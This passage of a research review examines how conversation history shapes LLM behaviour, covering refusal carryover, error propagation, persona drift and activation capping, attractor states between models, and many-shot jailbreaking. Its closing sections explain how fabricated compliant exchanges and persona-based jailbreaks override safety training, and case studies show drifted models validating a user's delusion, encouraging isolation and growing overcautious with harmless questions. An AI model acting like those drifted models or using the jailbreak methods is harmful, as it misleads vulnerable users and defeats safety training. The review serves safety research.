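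They interpret the drop after shuffling as a sign that carryover depends on a coherent topic. That may be true, but we would also expect the drop if the questions had produced most of the original effect. Shuffling removes both the similarity between questions and the coherence of the conversation, so it can't separate the two explanations. But it makes long runs of similar questions unlikely, so the part of the trace that remains above 1 is better evidence that history matters. That part is at most 0.12 and varies a good deal between models.

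The comparison of identical questions is closer to what we need. It suggests that carryover is real for refusal and sycophancy but much weaker than the headline figures imply. With a trace of 1.17, the influence of one refusal falls to about 3% after two turns, compared with 32% if the trace is 1.57. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since the last column covers only one model and a selected set of questions. The researchers also sorted conversations by what the model had happened to do instead of changing the previous reply themselves, so other parts of the history may have differed too.

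Questions that came up in more than one conversation give further evidence of a real effect. For 9% to 33% of them, depending on the dataset, Llama showed the behaviour in some replies but not in others. The model always chose its most likely next token, so these differences must have come almost entirely from the context. For most of the repeated questions, though, the context did not change the classification.

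Every conversation also began with a ready-made example, which for the refusal datasets was a refusal. It stayed in the context throughout, so these figures describe models that had already been given one refusal before they wrote anything. Simhi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one turn causes the behaviour in the next.

### The same question after different histories

In a cleaner experiment, the researcher keeps the final message fixed and varies what comes before it. Any systematic difference in the answers is then due to the history, though it isn't necessarily a fault. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared replies to the last message of a conversation with and without the preceding turns, and estimated that 44.7% differed materially. Replies with the full conversation scored 0.49 points higher on average on a scale from 0 to 4, presumably because people rely on what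 they have already said. To measure carryover, researchers need a final question that doesn't depend on the history.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, introduced a test of whether one task affects performance on the next. They gave a model six turns of one task, with correct answers filled in, and then a question from an unrelated task. After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra was lower than with no history in all four models they tested, by 8% for GPT-4 and 23% for Mistral-7B. But the margins of error were wide, and for GPT-3.5 the margin was larger than the effect. After six film-review classifications, accuracy on algebra rose by 12% for Mistral-7B but fell by 13% for Llama 2. The history had little effect when the final task was classifying reviews, with changes between −5% and +3%. The degree of difference between the two tasks explained little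 of the variation in these effects.

The baseline with no history leaves a gap. A decline could come from the switch of task, or from having any earlier conversation in the context. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, therefore compared two histories of equal length, one from the final task and one from a different task:

switch cost = 100 × (score after other task − score after same task) / score after same task

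In tests of four models that accept images, scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower after five turns of text tasks than after five turns of the same image task. Switching from images to text lowered scores by 1% to 8%. Changing the answer format lowered some models' scores, while changing the kind of reasoning required did little harm.

This design has the opposite weakness. Five correct examples of the final task teach the model how to do it, so part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from losing that help. Separating interference from lost help would take both baselines in one experiment. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether a mode persists, because a model can get an algebra problem wrong for reasons unrelated to an earlier news-summarising task. Counting the errors that fit the old task, such as answering "positive" to an equation, would give better evidence.

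*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) applied the design to refusal on nine commercial models. The final request was for a negative opinion about a type of institution, which models sometimes decline to give. It came either alone, after an unrelated request that the model had refused, or after a harmless question on the same topic that it had answered. If refusals carry over, the earlier refusal should lower compliance. It did so significantly on five models but raised compliance on two, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5.

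Answering an earlier question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 18 percentage points on average, whereas carryover would have raised it. Opus 5 even complied more often after refusing an earlier request than after answering one. Perhaps an earlier factual exchange makes a request for an unsupported opinion look more out of place. Jordan notes that the experiment did not include an unrelated harmless question, which would show whether changing the subject itself affects compliance. The results come from a single family of requests, but they make it hard to treat persistence of refusal as a general property of language models.

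### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

For errors, the evidence that history causes repetition is much stronger. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used a task so simple that the models rarely failed at the start. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to find its number in a list in the context and add it to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they put in the history, the less accurate the models were. This was true even of the largest models, which had near-perfect accuracy after an error-free history, so the length of the conversation did not cause their decline.

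Each turn in that task requires a new calculation, so the models could not have failed just by repeating an old answer. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied the simpler case in which the user asks the same question again. When the context contained a mistake, from the user or from the model's own earlier reply, the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by a further 14% or more. Here an answer persists, which doesn't require a mode that extends to other questions.

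Failed attempts in the context can also affect how a model approaches a problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems with and without one or two failed attempts in the context. The failed attempts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, though by much less in the strongest models. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% and GPT-5 from 89% to 88%. For an arithmetic puzzle, the researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written with a failed attempt in the context were more similar to that attempt than solutions written without it, even when the prompt said the attempt was wrong.

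The results conflict on whether reasoning helps. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models in *Contextual Drag* also reasoned, but still did worse after seeing a failed attempt. This may be because the Qwen3 models never referred back to their earlier answers while reasoning, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to check the failed attempt first, which forced them to work through it. Reasoning may help mainly when it lets a model start again from the original information.

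### Habits that pass from one model to another

A wrong answer or a refusal is a narrow piece of behaviour. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, looked at broader habits, such as how detailed a model's search queries are and how often it mentions checking its work. They had one model carry out the first part of a series of shopping, travel-planning or research tasks, and then handed the history to a second model. As a comparison, the second model did the whole series itself. The remaining instructions were identical. They measured each habit as

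shift = (habit with inherited history − own habit) / (other model's habit − own habit)

A shift of 0 means the second model kept its own habit, and 1 means it matched the first model. When Qwen3.5-27B took over shopping from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned budgets and verification far less than usual, almost as rarely as the smaller model. When the small model took over from the large one, it adopted the large one's habits, and its success rate in shopping rose by about 35 percentage points.

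A better predecessor also leaves better purchases behind, which could help the next model even if no habits transfer. The researchers therefore looked separately at pairs of runs in which both histories had the same pattern of successes and failures. Inheriting a stronger model's history still tended to improve results, and a weaker model's history still tended to worsen them. Replacing the history with summaries reduced the transfer of habits, improving results when the predecessor was weaker and worsening them when it was stronger.

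Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a mode, because the habits affect many actions and carry over to new tasks. It also gives some evidence about how a mode reaches later turns, because the second model cannot use the first one's cache and has to pick up the habits from the text. It may then store a representation of them in its own cache, but it doesn't need any activations from the first model.

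### How long the influence lasts

Evidence from replayed conversations suggests that long conversations don't recover from an early lapse, at least in work on a single task. The Markov chain implies that they should, because an old reply would matter less with every turn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance fell by 39% on average when users revealed a task over several turns. When all the pieces came in one message, models did nearly as well as with the original instructions. Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies in conversations of this kind with "Acknowledged" and recorded where each influential reply had been. The effect of replacing a reply was almost unrelated to its distance from the final message (a correlation of −0.005).

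Replaying a conversation can change the outcome by itself, even when the model always picks its most likely token. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, and only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. They therefore also replayed 40 conversations with one model, leaving the chosen reply unedited, and found that replacing the reply raised the score by 0.085 more than replaying alone. Deleting a reply also changes the position of everything after it, which could itself affect the results. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) avoided this by hiding the earlier replies while leaving all other positions unchanged. This improved accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points in five open models that answer questions about videos.

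The task probably explains why distance matters so little here. A wrong assumption in turn two remains relevant until the task is finished, whereas a refusal in turn two has little bearing on an unrelated request in turn nine. So we can't use a decay rate measured on separate questions, as in *Old Habits Die Hard*, to predict how long a mode will last in a conversation that keeps building on what the model said earlier.

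## Persona drift in long conversations

Persona drift is gradual movement away from the persona a model started with. When the model starts as the default Assistant, drift takes it towards some other character. For example, a chatbot that begins a conversation about loneliness with careful advice may end it by promising to be the user's companion forever. When a system prompt has assigned the model another character, drift usually takes it back towards the Assistant. A chatbot told to play a vampire may, after fifty questions about recipes and travel, answer the next one like any other assistant. Because these movements go in opposite directions, a mechanism that explains one may not explain the other.

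### Measuring distance from the Assistant

The most detailed evidence on drift away from the default comes from *The Assistant Axis*, which examined three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers listed 275 roles, including editors, jesters, oracles and hive minds, and used five system prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role from each model. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the responding model had fully taken on the role, taken it on while still identifying as an AI, or not taken it on at all.

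As in the recipe for persona vectors, the researchers averaged the activations over the replies that showed each role. They did the same for 1,200 replies that the model gave with neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", or with no system prompt. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

v = mean of *h* over default replies − mean of the vectors for fully adopted roles

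A reply's position is its average activation projected onto this direction, and a high value means the model is close to its default character.

Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so this one might have had no special importance. To check, the researchers left out the default Assistant and looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most. The leading direction was close to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The default Assistant lay within 3% of the edge of the range that the roles covered on this direction, but well inside the range on each of the next nine. The leading direction also ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models (correlations above 0.92). Characters inside these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant, although a different list of roles might have produced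 a different leading direction.

The axis appears to draw on something the models learned before they were trained as assistants. The researchers extracted it from the assistant-trained versions of two models and used it to steer the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Steering towards the Assistant end made the base models complete "My job is to" more often with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose.

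### Which conversations move the model

To see how the position changes over a conversation, the researchers had another model play the user in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. Each domain had five user characters with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three models as the simulated user, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in case one of them behaved unusually.

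In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy, they moved towards the other end and finished much lower. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, and nobody was trying to jailbreak them.

The researchers grouped the user messages by meaning and compared those that came before the model's highest and lowest positions on the Assistant axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the model near its default. The model moved away from its default when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested prose in a particular voice or disclosed something painful. Therapists are close to the Assistant end of the axis in the base models, so the drift can't come from the subject of therapy. A confidant or companion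 may instead be the more plausible character to reply to a vulnerable user.

The model may also be matching the user's manner. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* tracked Gemma 2 27B through 2,940 simulated conversations with users of contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model took on the user's style without being told to, with differences of 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations. Even with neutral users, the model's persona profile varied with the subject.

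The stability of coding conversations may not extend to long sessions in which a model works as a coding agent, but drift is hard to identify in those sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in such sessions, tests a reminder of about 78 tokens that combines a statement of the model's identity with an example of the required output format. The reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four kinds of strict formatting that the example didn't cover, but a placebo with the same structure and no persona content did just as well. A model that stops following a format late in a session and resumes after a reminder therefore hasn't necessarily lost and regained a persona.

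### How drift relates to harmful replies

A model that has left its default character may still behave well. To measure the risk of harmful replies, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 different first turns. They then followed each first turn with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, in separate conversations. The model gave harmful replies in the second turn more often when its position in the first turn was lower, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude.

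Squaring these correlations shows that the first-turn position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Positions near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, so the axis is better for identifying when a model is safe than when it is dangerous.

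This experiment provides little evidence about persistence, because the instruction to play the role was still in the context when the model was asked the harmful question. The instruction could have shaped both replies without the first reply affecting the second.

The researchers also built individual conversations that went wrong gradually. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user later mentioned that family members were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama began encouraging a user in severe distress to cut off contact with the world, and it failed to recognise an emergency. In both conversations, the model's position on the axis fell as its replies got worse. The researchers chose these cases to show what can happen, so the cases don't indicate how often it happens.

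### Does the drift sustain itself?

The researchers conclude that the model's position on the axis depends most strongly on the latest user message, rather than on where the model was before. This suggests that when the position falls turn after turn, the cause is not something building up inside the model. They converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to predict the position of the model's next reply. Across about 15,000 messages, the latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77). It accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

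If that is right, a drifted model should return to its default as soon as the user says something ordinary. But the two regressions don't test this directly. Both are special cases of a single equation:

position_t = a + b·message_t + φ·position_{t−1} + error

Here φ is the share of the previous position that carries over when the message is held fixed. Predicting the position from the message alone sets φ to 0. Predicting the change in position sets φ to 1, because the change is the new position minus the whole of the previous one. Neither regression estimates φ, which would measure a self-sustaining state.

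The reported figures fit a model with no carryover (φ = 0). Suppose the current message accounts for 65% of the variation in position. The change between two replies depends on both the current message and the previous one, so the current message can predict only part of the variation in that change. If successive messages were unrelated, it would predict about 32%. But successive messages in a conversation usually resemble each other, and if the positions they predict have a correlation of 0.55, the share falls to 10%.

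The same figures also fit a model that carries over most of its persona. Suppose φ is 0.8 and the messages have no influence, but each one reveals exactly how far the model had drifted in its last reply, because the user is reacting to that reply. The message would then account for 64% of the variation in position (0.8²) and 10% of the variation in the change from one reply to the next. This example is extreme, because no real message reveals the position exactly. But one message in the study begins "You're still hedging", which shows a good deal about the reply before it. The researchers acknowledge that the user's message depends on the conversation so far.

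Adding the previous position to the regression would help separate these cases, and the researchers already have the data to do this. If its coefficient, φ, were near 0 and the predictions barely improved, the latest message would be enough to explain the model's position. If φ were near 0.8, most of the message's apparent effect would come from the history it reflects.

Even this estimate could mislead, because an embedding misses some of what a message contains, and the previous position could stand in for the missing information. The analysis also pooled the four domains, so some of the R² must come from differences between them. Positions are higher in coding than in therapy, for example, and a message about software tests is enough to tell that the conversation is about coding. Repeating the regression within each domain would show how much of the R² these differences explain. A cleaner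 test would place the same user message after a conversation that had drifted and after one that hadn't, then compare the replies.

One of the case studies comes closer to such a test. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and Qwen's position dropped sharply. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, raised it. After enough ordinary questions, the position was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

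The model recovered even though nobody had told it to stop and both the jailbreak and the replies in character were still in the context. A strongly self-sustaining mode should not have weakened so easily. But the recovery took several ordinary requests, and one would have been enough if only the latest message mattered. Beckmann and Butlin's cache edit also changed the next persona while the final question stayed the same, so earlier replies have some influence, at least after one very unusual conversation. The evidence best fits partial carryover that new messages can outweigh.

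Drift can still build up when carryover is weak, because the user's messages change too. A slightly warmer reply may lead a lonely user to disclose more, which then leads the model to reply more warmly. This drift depends on both the user and the model, so it would stop if the user were replaced with one who asks for a checklist.

### Keeping the model within range

Steering towards the Assistant at every token reduces harmful replies, but it also pushes replies that had nothing wrong with them. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model's position falls below a threshold τ:

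h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here *v* has a length of 1. If τ is 5 and the position h·v is 8, the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. If the position is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2*v*, which raises the position to 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

To choose τ, the researchers looked at the positions of 912,000 replies, some from the default Assistant and some in character. The 25th percentile best balanced safety and ability. It was also close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so the cap should slightly adjust many of those too. Capping a single layer was not enough. Capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama worked best. These layers are deeper than those where adding a persona vector usually works best.

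The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Capping cut the harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering their performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Even so, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still produce harmful replies. The researchers also used these same tests to select the layers and the threshold, so capping might work less well on new jailbreaks.

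The 60% figure concerns personas imposed by a single prompt. The evidence on gradual drift consists of the case studies, which the researchers replayed with capping and the original user messages. This time Qwen discussed AI consciousness with suitable hedging and didn't endorse the user's theory. In the conversations about isolation, both models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people. Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but redirected or refused the unethical questions. A real user might have responded differently to the capped replies, so the replays don't show how a whole conversation would have gone.

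Researchers could also use capping to measure carryover directly. They could cap the model for the first ten turns of a conversation that usually causes drift, then remove the cap and send the original eleventh message. If the model went straight to the position it reached in the uncapped run, the message would be responsible for the shift, but if it stayed near the Assistant, the history of capped replies would be keeping it there.

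All three models are open, mid-sized and older than today's leading systems, and Qwen ran with its reasoning switched off. The main experiments used only simulated users. A current frontier model's default character could be much more stable, or it could be unstable in different conversations than these models were.

### Assigned personas that fade

Drift in the other direction starts from an assigned character. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models system prompts for eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. They instructed the models to stay in character even if the user asked whether they were an AI. The models ranged from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the conversations ran for just over 100 turns.

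One kind of conversation was an interview about the character's childhood, fears and favourite food. The other consisted of tasks and questions that real users had put to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. Generating a new 100-turn conversation for every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers generated each long conversation once and cut it at ten points, from no history to the full conversation. They asked the same test questions after each cut, so that only the history varied.

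Ratings of the replies for knowledge of the character, style and staying in role fell steadily in both kinds of conversation, and fell further in the one made up of tasks. The characters' scores on a personality test moved away from their proper values and towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers also searched for word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from ordinary ones. For example, "magnificent" was typical of answers from Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, while ordinary answers contained phrases such as "As an AI". With the full conversation in the context, there were 41% fewer of these patterns than with no history.

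The models were therefore returning to their default behaviour rather than simply becoming incoherent. At the start, models with a persona were more likely than the default to answer harmful questions, but this gap narrowed as the conversations went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first gave an evocative answer about how to hurt someone most, but after 102 turns it flatly refused. In the interviews, the models also increasingly refused harmless questions. A simple return to the default doesn't explain this, because they had already refused more of these questions than the default did. Larger models lost less of their character, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones.

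A second model judged most of these results. It agreed substantially with a human overall, and almost perfectly on whether a reply was a refusal, but barely better than chance on the quality of answers to general instructions (Cohen's κ of 0.12). The trends in fidelity and safety are therefore more reliable than those in general answer quality.

The fading is hard to explain if the model's own replies keep a mode going. After fifty turns of an interview, the context holds dozens of replies in Lestat's voice. On the Bayesian account, each is further evidence that Lestat is speaking, and on the retrieval account, each leaves a record of Lestat in the cache. Both accounts therefore predict that the character should get stronger. Something must outweigh this effect. In conversations made up of tasks, it is plausibly the user's messages, since people ask assistants for things like shortbread recipes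 more often than they ask characters like Lestat. That explanation works less well for the interviews. There, small lapses may add up, because a reply that is slightly out of character gives the next one a weaker example to follow.

### Attention decay

An earlier explanation is that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows, and newer text outweighs it. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), suggested this attention decay as a cause.

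The arithmetic of attention makes this plausible. Attention weights add up to one, so more text means more competition. Suppose that a system prompt has *n* tokens, the rest of the context has *m*, and each token of the system prompt matches the current query better than the others by a margin *s*, after the usual scaling. The system prompt then receives

share = n·e^s / (n·e^s + m)

With no margin, a system prompt of 200 tokens gets 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in a context of 100,000. To keep its 20% in the longer context, it needs a margin of 4.8, which gives each of its tokens about 125 times the weight of any other. The exponential makes such a margin possible, so attention to the system prompt doesn't have to decay, but the network must have learned to pick out the system prompt that sharply.

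Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. The longest conversations filled no more than about three quarters of any model's context window, so the system prompt was always available to the model. The researchers also suspect that the growing conversation dilutes the prompt's effect. On questions about the character's own story and expertise, the decline was about the same in interviews and task conversations, as expected from dilution. But other measures fell faster in task conversations, even at the same number of tokens, so the decline depends on the content of the conversation as well as its length.

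Attention decay can't explain drift away from the default Assistant, at least in the experiments on the Assistant Axis, because those models had no system prompt whose influence could fade. Their default character comes from the weights, which don't change as the conversation grows. This may be why an assigned persona is at a disadvantage, since it depends on text that can lose influence.

If dilution is the problem, repeating the instructions near the end of the context should help. *AI YOU Town* (2026) compared a persona prompt given once with a persona memory that the software refreshed periodically. On the test from *Persistent Personas?*, refreshing raised the style score by 0.91 and the knowledge score by 0.85. In a 100-turn game of Werewolf in which seven agents accused and tried to persuade each other, refreshing reduced personality drift in three of four models. The largest reduction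 was in GPT-4o mini, from 0.036 to 0.008, while Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted little either way. But the refreshed memory could contain updated information as well as the original prompt, so the gain may not come from its position alone.

A persona can also outlast its instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking? (2026)* reports that after an agent lost its system-level persona, the conversation history could either sustain or destabilise the persona.

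### When both speakers are models

A human user can change the subject or leave. When two models talk to each other, each reply becomes the other's next message, so a small tendency can feed on itself. Let *p* be how far a reply leans towards some trait, such as flattery, and suppose that each speaker responds to the last message according to

next p = b·p + c

where *b* is how strongly a speaker matches its partner and *c* is its own slight leaning. With b = 0.8 and c = 0.1, a conversation that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.24, and eventually settles at c/(1 − b) = 0.5. That is five times the original leaning, and it would return there after a disturbance. Neither speaker in this example carries anything over except the last message.

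In the best-known case, copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other repeatedly fell into a state of "spiritual bliss", according to Anthropic's 2025 system card as summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). In more than 90% of their conversations, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols with an extremely small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy reflected its partner's positive tendencies back in slightly stronger form, much as in the equation. Kenneth Li and colleagues' finding of drift within eight rounds also came from Llama 2 70B talking to itself.

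Ko and Geiping tested whether such end states are common. They had models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The speakers were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result reflected the reply's manner more than its subject. They then compared the final replies, or endpoints.

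In self-play, the models' replies started in a shared region, and each model's replies moved towards a separate region as the conversation went on. The same happened when both speakers had the neutral role of discussant, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar places. This is reasonable evidence that a model's conversations with itself tend towards a characteristic manner.

The number Ko and Geiping give for the separation is less convincing. For each model, they divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of its own, and treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But for any two groups of points,

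average squared distance between groups = spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between centres

The ratio is therefore above 1 for any two groups that aren't each a single point, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. The reported scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and four of the eight are below 2, so some of the regions must overlap considerably.

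In mixed play, the partners usually became more alike. Ko and Geiping measure this as

contraction = 1 − (distance between endpoints in mixed play / distance between endpoints in self-play)

The models influenced each other but mostly kept their own manner. Across 17 pairings, they closed an average of 23.6% of the distance between them. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart than in self-play.

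The influence was often one-sided. The researchers drew a line from each model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and measured how far along it the model moved in mixed play, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku, which moved each partner more than that partner moved it. These averages are probably too high. When a model's self-play endpoint is unusual by chance, a second conversation will tend to end closer to the model's average, and some of that shift is counted as movement towards the partner. This bias should matter less when comparing two models, provided their replies vary by similar amounts.

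The models also moved sideways by about 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints, which on average was more than they moved towards their partners. A conversation between two models can therefore end up somewhere that neither would have reached by talking to itself, although some of the sideways movement must be ordinary variation between runs.

To interpret the regions, Ko and Geiping had a judge model score each turn for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33 compared with 0.12 for the next model, and its partners began to do the same. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban describe a similar problem in training dialogues generated by pairs of models, where one speaker gradually starts to mirror the other. They call this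 echoing.

Style and opinion did not always change together. After each turn, the models answered a questionnaire about their position on the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they had been assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position throughout, even as its replies came to resemble its opponent's. Checking only whether a model still held its assigned view would have missed this change in style.

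These experiments used only the text of the replies, so the attractors observed are properties of conversations. To test whether anything inside the models also sustains them, a researcher could let two copies of a model settle into their usual manner, then replace one with an ordinary user who asks for help with a spreadsheet. If the remaining copy answered normally at once, the exchange of messages would have been maintaining the manner. If the manner lasted for several more turns, the copy's own earlier replies would be helping to maintain it.

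## Many-shot jailbreaking as a switch of mode

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with such requests, then adds a new request. The invented replies appear in place of the model's own earlier turns, and with enough of them the model becomes likely to comply too. Because the attacker writes the history, any change it causes in the model's behavior is an effect of the context. Such an effect is hard to establish in ordinary conversations, where the model writes its own earlier turns.

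*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that the attack worked on several prominent models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested to adopt the unwanted behaviour.

### A power law in the number of shots

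Anil and colleagues measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular unwanted reply. On average, it fell with the number of shots *n* according to a power law:

loss = C·n^(−α) + K

Here *C* sets the height of the curve, *α* sets how quickly further examples lower it, and *K* is a floor that it never goes below. (This *α* is not the discount in the equation for taking on a persona.) If *K* is zero, taking logarithms gives

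log(loss) = log C − α·log n

which is a straight line with intercept log *C* and slope −*α*.

The researchers tracked this line during safety training. Training on examples of good replies and reinforcement learning that rewards such replies both raised the intercept, so the models became less likely to misbehave when the prompt contained no examples. The slope hardly changed. The same happened when the researchers trained a model to respond well to the attack itself, using up to ten shots.

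Suppose that *C* is 10, *α* is 0.5, *K* is 0 and the unwanted reply is a single word, so its probability is e^(−loss). The table compares training that doubles *C* with training that halves *α*.

| Shots | Before training | After doubling C | After halving α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| 400 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 10.7% |
| 1,600 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 20.6% |

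With 25 shots, doubling *C* and halving *α* look about equally effective. But doubling *C* only means that an attacker who needed *n* shots now needs m = 2^(1/α)·n for the same effect, because 2C·m^(−α) = C·n^(−α). When *α* is 0.5, that is four times as many. After halving *α*, reaching 36.8% takes 10,000 shots instead of 100. Only a slope (*α*) of zero or a higher floor (*K*) would prevent the switch. If *K* were 5, the probability could never exceed e^(−5), or 0.7%. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in *K* during training.

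A delay may be good enough for a model with a short context window. The researchers doubted that it was a lasting solution, partly because other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again.

The loss depends on the exact wording of a reply. For a long reply, much of the loss comes from how hard the words are to predict, so some of the decline may come from the model learning the style of the examples rather than becoming more willing to comply. The power law also isn't specific to harmful behaviour. Anil and colleagues found it on trivia and common-sense questions too, and within the Claude 2.0 family the larger models often learned faster from examples. The researchers suspected that the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to block without damaging that useful ability.

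### Inferring a compliant character

On the Bayesian account, the attack works like the persona experiments described earlier, but with a more dangerous persona. Safety training gives a low prior to a character that complies with harmful requests, and the examples in the prompt gradually outweigh that prior.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (2024) by fitting several curves to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The curves derived from Bayes' rule had average errors of 0.160 to 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. We therefore can't infer from the shape of the curve whether the model is doing Bayesian inference.

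The Bayesian curves are more useful for interpreting the effects of training because they separate a behaviour's prior from how well the model knows that behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training, which lowered the prior of harmful behaviour. With enough examples, the weight on that behaviour still rose close to its maximum. This matches the pattern of a higher intercept with an unchanged slope.

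They also trained small networks on artificial tasks, where they could check what the networks had learned. Further training on one favoured task at first changed mainly the priors. Damaging the networks' knowledge of the other tasks took more training, especially in larger networks. Training instead on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs soon suppressed the other tasks so thoroughly that examples could not bring them back, but with more of this training the preferred outputs became less likely too. So training can remove a mode rather than just make it improbable, at least in a toy network, but it may also weaken the behaviour it is meant to promote.

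*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applies a Bayesian account with two modes, safe and harmful, to models that accept images. Its experiments used at most 12 examples, adversarially altered to make them more effective. GPT-5.4 gave harmful replies 36% of the time with eight harmful text examples, 12% when six of the eight were replaced by harmless ones, and 11% with no examples. This fits the idea that safe examples count as evidence against the harmful mode.

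The increase with more examples fits Zhang and colleagues' equation less well. In the equation's simplest form, every example adds the same amount to the log odds. If we assume that the harmful mode always complies and the safe mode never does, GPT-5.4's log odds rose by 1.2 over the first four text examples and by only 0.8 over the next eight. Zhang and colleagues include a correction for examples that repeat each other, which could explain the smaller rise, but they did not measure the repetition separately.

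They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B and found that two clusters described its activations better than one, three or four. This is some support for discrete modes, although the clusters might only separate refusals from answers.

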